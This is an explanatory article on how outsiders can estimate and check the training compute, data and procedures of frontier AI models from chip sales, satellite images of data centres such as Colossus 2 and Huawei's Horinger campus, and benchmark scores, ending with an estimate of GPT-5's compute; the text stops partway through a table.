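# Can outsiders verify how a frontier AI model was trained without the developer's cooperation?

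## What outsiders would have to verify, and what they can observe

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Beyond what the law requires, these companies choose how much to disclose about training, and lately they have disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Their average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and several companies, but some developers did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published a training-compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford HAI's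 *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

Researchers, regulators and rival governments who want the missing facts therefore have to infer them from outside. An outsider here is anyone without access to the developer's staff, records, code or unreleased model. A regulator is an outsider until it uses its legal powers to demand documents.

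### Three questions about a model

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pretraining a frontier model takes trillions of tokens and thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on example answers, or lets it attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs (distillation).

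An outsider can ask how much computation the training took, which data went in, and what procedure the developer used to turn the data into a model. Rules could apply to any of these. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agreement that caps the computation of a training run, or that requires certain types of data or certain training algorithms. The answers are largely independent. For example, a developer could use the same amount of computation to train on licensed books or pirated ones.

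Computation, data and algorithms also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. Computation needs physical resources such as chips, electricity and cooling. Choices of data and algorithm are recorded in files and code, and an outsider without access to those mostly has to infer the choices from how the finished model behaves.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a speed. There are two standard formulas, and they start from different facts. One counts the operations that the model's size and data require:

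**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the 6. When the model makes its prediction for a token, each parameter takes part in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4 more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

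Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. It also leaves out part of the computation for attention, which relates tokens to one another. That part is usually small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2 percent of the total for its own pretraining run.

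The other formula starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates the training compute of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT in its method notes, *Estimation*. OpenAI had reported roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch assumed both the utilisation and the number format, on which the peak speed depends.

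Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 percent, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Some recently reported runs are well below that range. The Beam run reached 21 percent in steady operation, and 18 percent once its developers counted the slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller model, gives an average of about 21 percent in pretraining and 8 percent in a later phase. Utilisation is probably lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently, but it is unclear how much lower.

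Suppose an outsider learns that a developer ran 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 35 days on one model. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Even with the chips and dates known, the estimate of actual compute depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieved. It is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 percent utilisation and 6 × 10²⁴ at 20 percent, which differ by a factor of two and a half.

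For this reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows the parameters and tokens. It labels a figure "confident" if the 90 percent confidence interval is within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time.

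### What evidence reaches outsiders

Hardware evidence usually covers many kinds of chip, so analysts convert it to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These rates are specifications, and real performance can differ.

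The table sets the main kinds of evidence against the three questions.

| Evidence | How much compute? | Which data? | Which procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | The capacity of a site, which limits what could run there | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Chip sales and financial filings | The capacity or spending of a company | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| The model's outputs and speed | A rough idea of its size | Signs of particular texts | Signs of distillation |
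| Released weights | The exact number of parameters | Stronger tests for particular texts | Signs of descent from another model |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | Possibly the figure itself | Possibly the sources | Possibly the method |

Outsiders cannot easily infer the compute used to train one model from a company's total capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, so records of who bought the chips do not show who trained on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to serving users.

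Most of the remainder does not go into released models either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 percent at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations could be different because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. An outsider who knew exactly which chips a company had could still overestimate the computing used to train one model by a factor of ten if they assumed that all of the chips had worked on it.

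Released weights are better evidence, but they supply only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the operation count. Anyone can count the parameters, and a full description of the architecture allows a close estimate. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 210 million parameters for the original 2017 Transformer model, compared with 213 million reported. The weights don't contain the number of training tokens, so it has to come from another source.

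When neither formula is usable, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the developer used compute about as efficiently as the developers of the other models.

A model's outputs can also mislead outsiders about how it was trained. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a Z.ai model, often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Z.ai might have trained it on Claude's outputs, but it might equally have picked this up from web text containing a lot of AI-generated writing. Denain and Wu give the observation little weight.

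### Estimates, evidence and proof

How good an answer must be depends on its intended use. An estimate, which is a best guess with a margin of error, is often enough for tracking trends across an industry. Evidence good enough to justify an inquiry must make a violation likely enough that a regulator may reasonably demand documents or a government may reasonably ask for an explanation. This evidence can turn out to be wrong without great damage. Proof good enough to act on must support a fine, a court judgment or an accusation against another state, and withstand the reply of an accused party that holds all the records. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that such proof in nuclear arms control rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently.

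An estimate with a wide margin of error can still support a firm conclusion if it is far enough from the relevant threshold. EngGPT2's developers report a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. If they had not reported it and an outsider had estimated the same figure with Epoch AI's widest margin, the top of the range would have been 1.8 × 10²⁴, still well below the threshold. But an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵, even with the narrowest margin, would range from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵. Because that range includes the threshold, the estimate could justify an inquiry at most.

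### Why most alarms can be false

Many of the methods in later sections give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a text was in the training data or whether one model derives from another. How likely a "yes" is to be correct depends on how accurate the test is and how common violations are (the base rate).

Take a test that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant cases, and suppose that one case in 1,000 is a violation. Among 100,000 cases there are then 100 violations, of which the test flags 80. There are also 99,900 compliant cases, of which it flags 999. So 80 of the 1,079 flagged cases are real:

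**80 ÷ (80 + 999) ≈ 7 percent**

In this example, a flagged developer is about 93 percent likely to be innocent, even though the false positive rate is only 1 percent. That rate means the test is wrong about 1 percent of compliant cases, not that a flagged developer is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

The same test works far better on a short list of suspects. If one case in ten on the list is a violation, a flagged case is about 90 percent likely to be real. A second test also helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Running one with the same error rates on the 1,079 flagged cases would leave about 64 real violations and 10 false alarms. Arms-control designers plan for a second test from the start. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a scheme for finding nuclear warheads on satellites that allows a false positive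 rate of 1 in 1,000 and follows up each flagged case with a closer inspection.

Without the developer's cooperation, outsiders may have no way to inspect a case more closely. Nobody knows the base rate of hidden training runs or undisclosed distillation, so any percentage like the 7 percent above depends partly on a guess when applied to a real case.

### Silent developers and developers that hide

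A silent developer does not publish its training compute, but it builds its data centres openly, buys chips through ordinary channels and serves its model without disguising it. Silence about compute and data is now normal in the industry, so it is very weak evidence of wrongdoing. A developer that hides changes the signals that outsiders rely on, for instance by disguising a facility or altering what outsiders can learn from the model.

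The distinction between silence and concealment matters because researchers measure a method's error rates on cases where they already know the answer. These are mostly published models and documented buildings, which nobody tried to conceal. The error rates should therefore apply reasonably well to a silent developer that otherwise resembles the sample, but there is no such reason to trust them for a developer that hides. If concealment cut the detection rate in the worked example from 80 percent to 20 percent, the test would miss most violations, and the share of flagged cases that were real violations would fall to 2 percent.

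Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that outsiders can mostly detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody conceals them. They cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the top of that range would be difficult to hide, and they describe the subject as under-investigated. Outsiders may also have failed to locate a facility that nobody is hiding. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but placed only 15 percent in facilities it had identified, largely because it had looked only for the big ones.

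States can gather more evidence than researchers can. They have national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence, which let them monitor another party without its consent. The term comes from the US-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

Wasil and colleagues list five such methods for AI: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Unlike most work on companies that stay silent, they assume an opponent who is trying to hide, and they name at least one way around each method. They expect these methods to detect large-scale infrastructure but to do poorly against determined concealment and violations that exist only in software. Questions about training data and procedure must therefore be answered mostly by testing the model itself, where the developer controls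 the interface and can change what outsiders see far more easily than it can move physical infrastructure.

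## Data centres measured from satellite images

An AI data centre is a building, or group of neighbouring buildings, that holds AI chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The largest draw as much electricity as a city, and commercial satellites can photograph them at any stage of construction. Epoch AI uses such photographs to publish estimates of computing capacity. Its first estimates, released with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), covered 13 sites, all in the United States. By late November 2026 they covered 96 sites, with a combined IT power (the electrical power that the computers draw, excluding cooling and other overheads) of 15.1 gigawatts (GW). Including those overheads, the total was 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

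### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as its main leads for finding data centres. For example, Epoch's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large patch of newly cleared land with buildings on it, and saw that the buildings matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they also came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

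From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch tells them apart by three signs that it expects to see together:

- **Cooling units.** These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment rarely fits indoors.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel and stand in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
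- **A substation.** This is where power arrives from the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels about ten metres across, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were closed. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

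Permits provide some details that the images don't show. A US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the paperwork gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case adding up the generators' capacities gives a rough estimate of peak power. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest new sites have much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and many local governments do not put permits online.

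### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the data centre has to remove. A site's cooling equipment is therefore a good guide to its power use, which is in turn a guide to its computing capacity and cost, as Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch explained to 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

To get from a photograph to a number, Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then convert heat into power:

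**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

Lights and power supplies also give off heat, so the cooling capacity has to be somewhat larger than the IT power. The cooling overhead corrects for this. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole site divided by its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

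The next step is from power to chips:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch uses a single factor of 1.74 to cover both overheads. If such a chip drew 1,000 watts, a site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 of them. Epoch then converts the chips to H100e, taking the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

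One weakness of this method is that its formulas depend on the type of chip, which no satellite can see. When the owner has not disclosed its chips, Epoch infers the type from estimates of what the owner had recently bought, allowing about three months between sale and use. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to extract from images. Epoch's method has estimated power better than their argument suggests, but they still seem to be right about chip type.

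### Two sites with something to check against

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is one of the few places where outsiders can compare the cooling model with a documented figure. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

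**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW**

The two figures for cooling capacity differ by less than 1 percent, but even an accurate figure for cooling capacity can greatly overstate IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, less than half the 175 MW or more that the first formula would give with a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their rating. Cooling capacity is therefore safer to use as an upper limit on IT power than as an estimate of it.

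Omaha also shows how much computing capacity depends on the chips. Epoch estimates that the first building, which opened in 2024, has about 40,000 H100e. The third, which it estimates opened in June 2026, adds about 111,000 H100e with the same 79 MW, because Google's newer chips do more work per watt. An estimate based on the right power but the wrong chip generation could therefore be off by a factor of nearly three. Epoch projects that a fifth building would add about 400,000 H100e in 2028.

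Epoch had six figures for power at Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from Epoch's own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The highest is 1.37 times the lowest, a fairly narrow spread for methods that start from such different evidence. But the figures may not be fully independent, because more than one could be based on a company's own statements.

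### How large the errors are

Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it reports 100 MW, the true value is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. Most estimates of a model's training compute are considerably less precise, and even those Epoch labels "confident" can be off by a factor of 3.

The largest known source of error is how operators run their cooling units, which affects how much heat each unit can remove. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference, such as a power figure calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent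 of the reference value. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using that same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. The model will probably be somewhat less accurate at new sites.

Some errors come from misidentifying equipment rather than measuring it imprecisely. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The researchers noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was implausible for a building of that size. They might well have missed a similar mistake that made the estimate only 50 percent too high.

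The method also does not work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. A lack of visible fans is therefore weak evidence that a site has no AI chips, even when the owner is not trying to hide them, as Amazon presumably was not. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

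### How much of the world's computing is on the map

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The share was about 15 percent in November 2025, and Epoch's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on Epoch's figures for chip sales.

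Epoch's project has not located roughly half of the world's AI chips. Many of them may be in sites below 100 MW, which get less news coverage and have fewer permits. Epoch also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and its coverage is still mostly American.

Satellite images alone would probably not reveal a data centre that a developer, or a state under an agreement, had kept out of the news and the permit files. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch's project judges that images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Even very large ones can look too generic, and smaller ones may occupy part of an existing building. Images are much better for following a site whose location is already known.

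### Checking what companies claim

Once outsiders know where a site is, they can compare satellite images of it with its owner's claims. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna Data Centers, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows large areas of bare ground where foundations were still missing, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

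A better-known case is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that the site was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch replied on X that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach 1 GW until May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) included both posts and put the visible cooling at about 350 MW.

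Musk's claim was almost three times the estimate, a gap too large for the margin of error to explain. Even if the cooling units removed twice as much heat as Epoch's model predicts, the most that their specifications allow, they would support only 700 MW. The claim is too high whether Musk meant IT power or the power of the whole site.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records how the site grew. The last row of the table is from Winer (2026), *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, which reports Epoch's newer figures.

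| Date | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| 28 October 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |

Total facility power in October was about 1,680 MW. If the ratio of total power to IT power was similar earlier in the year, the site as a whole passed 1 GW between April and mid-June, close to Epoch's January forecast. Epoch's earlier forecast, made in November 2025, was too optimistic, as it expected the site to pass 1 GW in February. Measuring what has already been built seems much easier than predicting when the rest will be finished.

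SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing later provided a check on these estimates. It describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean the power of the AI servers. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 239 MW, the figure in the table. Epoch had counted 121 chillers at the site in September 2025, enough for about 200 MW, so the images and the filing roughly agree. For June, the filing implies about 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power. Epoch calculated about 850 MW from the cooling and about 900 MW from the gas turbines. The published June number therefore comes from the company, and the images support it to within about 10 percent.

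On 6 December 2026, Musk made another such claim, saying that Colossus 2 would be about twice its October size within about 30 days. That would be roughly 2.5 GW of IT power, while Epoch had projected 1.776 GW for the first quarter of 2027. New satellite images should show whether the claim was correct.

In Ajman and in January at Colossus 2, the companies had claimed more than they had. Missing equipment at a known address is about the easiest thing to detect by satellite. Detecting more equipment than a company admits to is harder, but it has happened at Colossus 1, xAI's older site in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the surplus, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines. But the site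 was already known, the large machines were in the open, and local residents had a strong reason to look.

### Evidence from power supply and heat

A site's size can also be estimated from its power supply, without identifying cooling units. In May 2025 the Memphis utility stated that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW through an old substation and 142 MW through a new one. The Federation of American Scientists found a third substation in satellite images, about as large as the new one, and inferred that it would carry about 150 MW. This matched the additional 150 MW that xAI had requested. The inference relied on the utility's figure for the new substation, so it could not have been made from the images alone.

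Grid records can also miss most of a site's power supply. In mid-May 2026, according to the energy data company Cleanview, Colossus 2, one of the world's largest AI data centres, had no utility power. It ran on an estimated 59 gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, which had about 1.3 GW of capacity and were visible in satellite images. In August the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power utility, agreed to supply two of the buildings with a little over 100 MW. An outsider who estimated the site's power from that agreement alone would have arrived at less than a tenth of the turbines' capacity.

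Cooling and power supply show how much power a site could use, but actual use is lower. Epoch puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, could in principle narrow this range. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site started running and what equipment it has. Using satellites for this is newer. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it could pick up heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but treats this as a subject for future research. So far, public thermal imaging has mostly provided evidence that a site is switched on. More exact readings would improve estimates of power use, but would do little to distinguish training a model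 from answering users' questions, because chips heat up in much the same way during both.

### What the size of a site settles

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres that Epoch has found in China. Huawei discloses much less about it than SpaceX does about Colossus 2, so estimates of its capacity rely more on the images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because its roofs had far fewer cooling towers, too few for dense AI servers. The cooling model gave an estimate of 286 MW of IT power for the remaining four buildings.

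Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. One image has what looks like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" beside them, which appear when an object moves while the satellite records one colour after another. The fourth looked finished but inactive, and Epoch expected it to start up in December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the three active buildings at 170 MW. This is lower than 286 MW because it leaves out the fourth building and assumes that servers fill about 76 percent of the racks, the occupancy rate reported for the wider Horinger area. Epoch then inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is much wider than a factor of 1.4, as expected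 when chip type and rack occupancy are both inferred.

Such a site could carry out a large training run very quickly. Epoch gives its peak speed as 1.60 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. At 30 percent utilisation, the time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would be:

**10²⁵ ÷ (1.60 × 10²⁰ × 0.30) ≈ 208,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 days**

The uncertainty about the chips makes little difference here. The run would take 5.4 days at the low end of the interval and 1.4 days at the high end. Training with 16-bit numbers, which chips usually process at half the speed, would double these times. The calculation also assumes that all three buildings work as a single cluster, but Epoch warns that neighbouring buildings may not be networked together. One building with half the capacity would need about five days.

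Capacity sets an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. If the whole Horinger site ran for a year at 30 percent utilisation, it would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a claim that Huawei had trained a model there in a year with ten times as much would be false. Capacity can also be compared between sites. Horinger has about one-eighteenth of the capacity that Epoch estimated for Colossus 2 in October.

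But a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use less than 1 percent of the computing the site can do in a year. Images taken months apart would look the same whether Huawei had done one such run, fifty or none. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users and purposes. Huawei says in its documents that its servers are mainly for training and running large models, which could mean almost any mix of the two.

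### Who uses the chips, and for what

Satellite images can miss a change in which developer uses a data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. This transferred the use of about 276,000 H100e from one developer to another. The note on the 15 June image in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* reports no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels.

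Epoch knows about the new user because the companies announced it. Announcements also identified the users it lists for Colossus 2, which are Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI unit. Where nobody has announced a user, Epoch has to guess or leave the question open. For example, it marks Google DeepMind's use of Omaha as "speculative" and names no user for Horinger. Cloud companies often keep secret which customer rents which site, and several customers can share one.

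Even when a data centre's user is known, that user could be running experiments, training a model for release or serving customers, and Epoch's database does not distinguish between these uses. To connect a site with a particular model, an outsider needs a statement from the developer, a leak or some other record of which chips were used for that model and for how long.

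## The training compute of GPT-5, estimated without OpenAI's figures

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without publishing its training compute. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times its figure for GPT-4. OpenAI had previously raised training compute roughly a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, so GPT-5 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 also took less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Both conclusions concern the final training run, which produced the released model.

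### What the figure rests on

Epoch AI grades its GPT-5 estimate "speculative", so the 90 percent interval runs from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 31 either side of the central figure. The lower end is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the central figure is well above it. The uncertainty about compute may be smaller than this, because Epoch grades each model by the most uncertain of its recorded values, which can include parameter count and dataset size. The grades are also partly a matter of judgement. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate in its method notes, but grades it "likely" in its table of models.

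OpenAI has not reported GPT-5's parameter count and training tokens, or the chips and time used to train it, so outsiders lack the inputs for both standard formulas. Speculative estimates typically use plausible ranges for these missing values. The table lists the evidence outsiders can use and roughly how much error each piece allows.

| Input | Where an outsider gets it | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
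| Number of chips and length of the run | Secondhand reports and plausible ranges | Probably most of the factor of 31 |
| Number format | A guess from the developer and the year | A factor of 2 between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers |
| Utilisation | The typical range of 30 to 50 percent | A factor of 1.7 |
| Amount of post-training | Guesses about how far OpenAI had scaled it | A factor of 2 if it might equal pretraining |
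| Spending | Press reports of OpenAI's budget | Gives only a loose upper limit |
| Price and speed | OpenAI's public interface | A rough clue to the parameters, none to the tokens |
| Test scores | Public benchmarks | A factor of 86 between two plausible comparisons |

Even a fairly well-reported input, such as OpenAI's spending, can be imprecise. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported by The Information, a technology news site. The 2024 figure depends on how long OpenAI is assumed to take to pay off its hardware. The reports gave $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", which Epoch took to be one year's share of hardware paid off over two years. If OpenAI pays off its hardware over four years, the total becomes $7 billion.

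Epoch's figures for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, are about $500 million and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives a price for converting dollars into compute of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price, $9 billion would buy 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If final training runs used 9.6 percent of that compute, the share that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, all the models OpenAI released in the year would account for about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 13 times the estimate for GPT-5, so the budget sets only a very loose upper limit on the model's training compute.

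### Why GPT-5 may have used less than GPT-4.5

Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques made post-training much more productive and led to "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would perform as well. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

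This explains how OpenAI could have managed with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality data, which takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

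This conclusion is inferred rather than measured, and the reasoning is weakest on the amount of post-training. In Epoch's illustration, the two models' totals would be equal if OpenAI had spent $182 million on post-training GPT-5 instead of $2 million. Epoch also cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, this 91-fold increase would take about eight months, less than the roughly eleven months between the techniques' appearance and GPT-5's release. Epoch would answer that OpenAI did not have the data or the time for experiments to go that far, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot observe it directly.

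### Compute inferred from test scores

When both formulas fail, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, checks that the estimate stays reasonable when some scores are left out, and combines the estimate with what is known about the developer's hardware.

The choice of comparison models matters a lot. When Epoch applied the method to leading 2024 models, it compared them only with models whose efficiency was about the same as that of Meta's Llama 3 family or better.

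Epoch's own data allow a simple check of how well scores track compute. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed from 1,324 scores of 179 models. They assume that

**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Compute does not appear in the formula, so comparing the index with compute is not circular. These are some of the models for which Epoch AI lists both:

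| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grade | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
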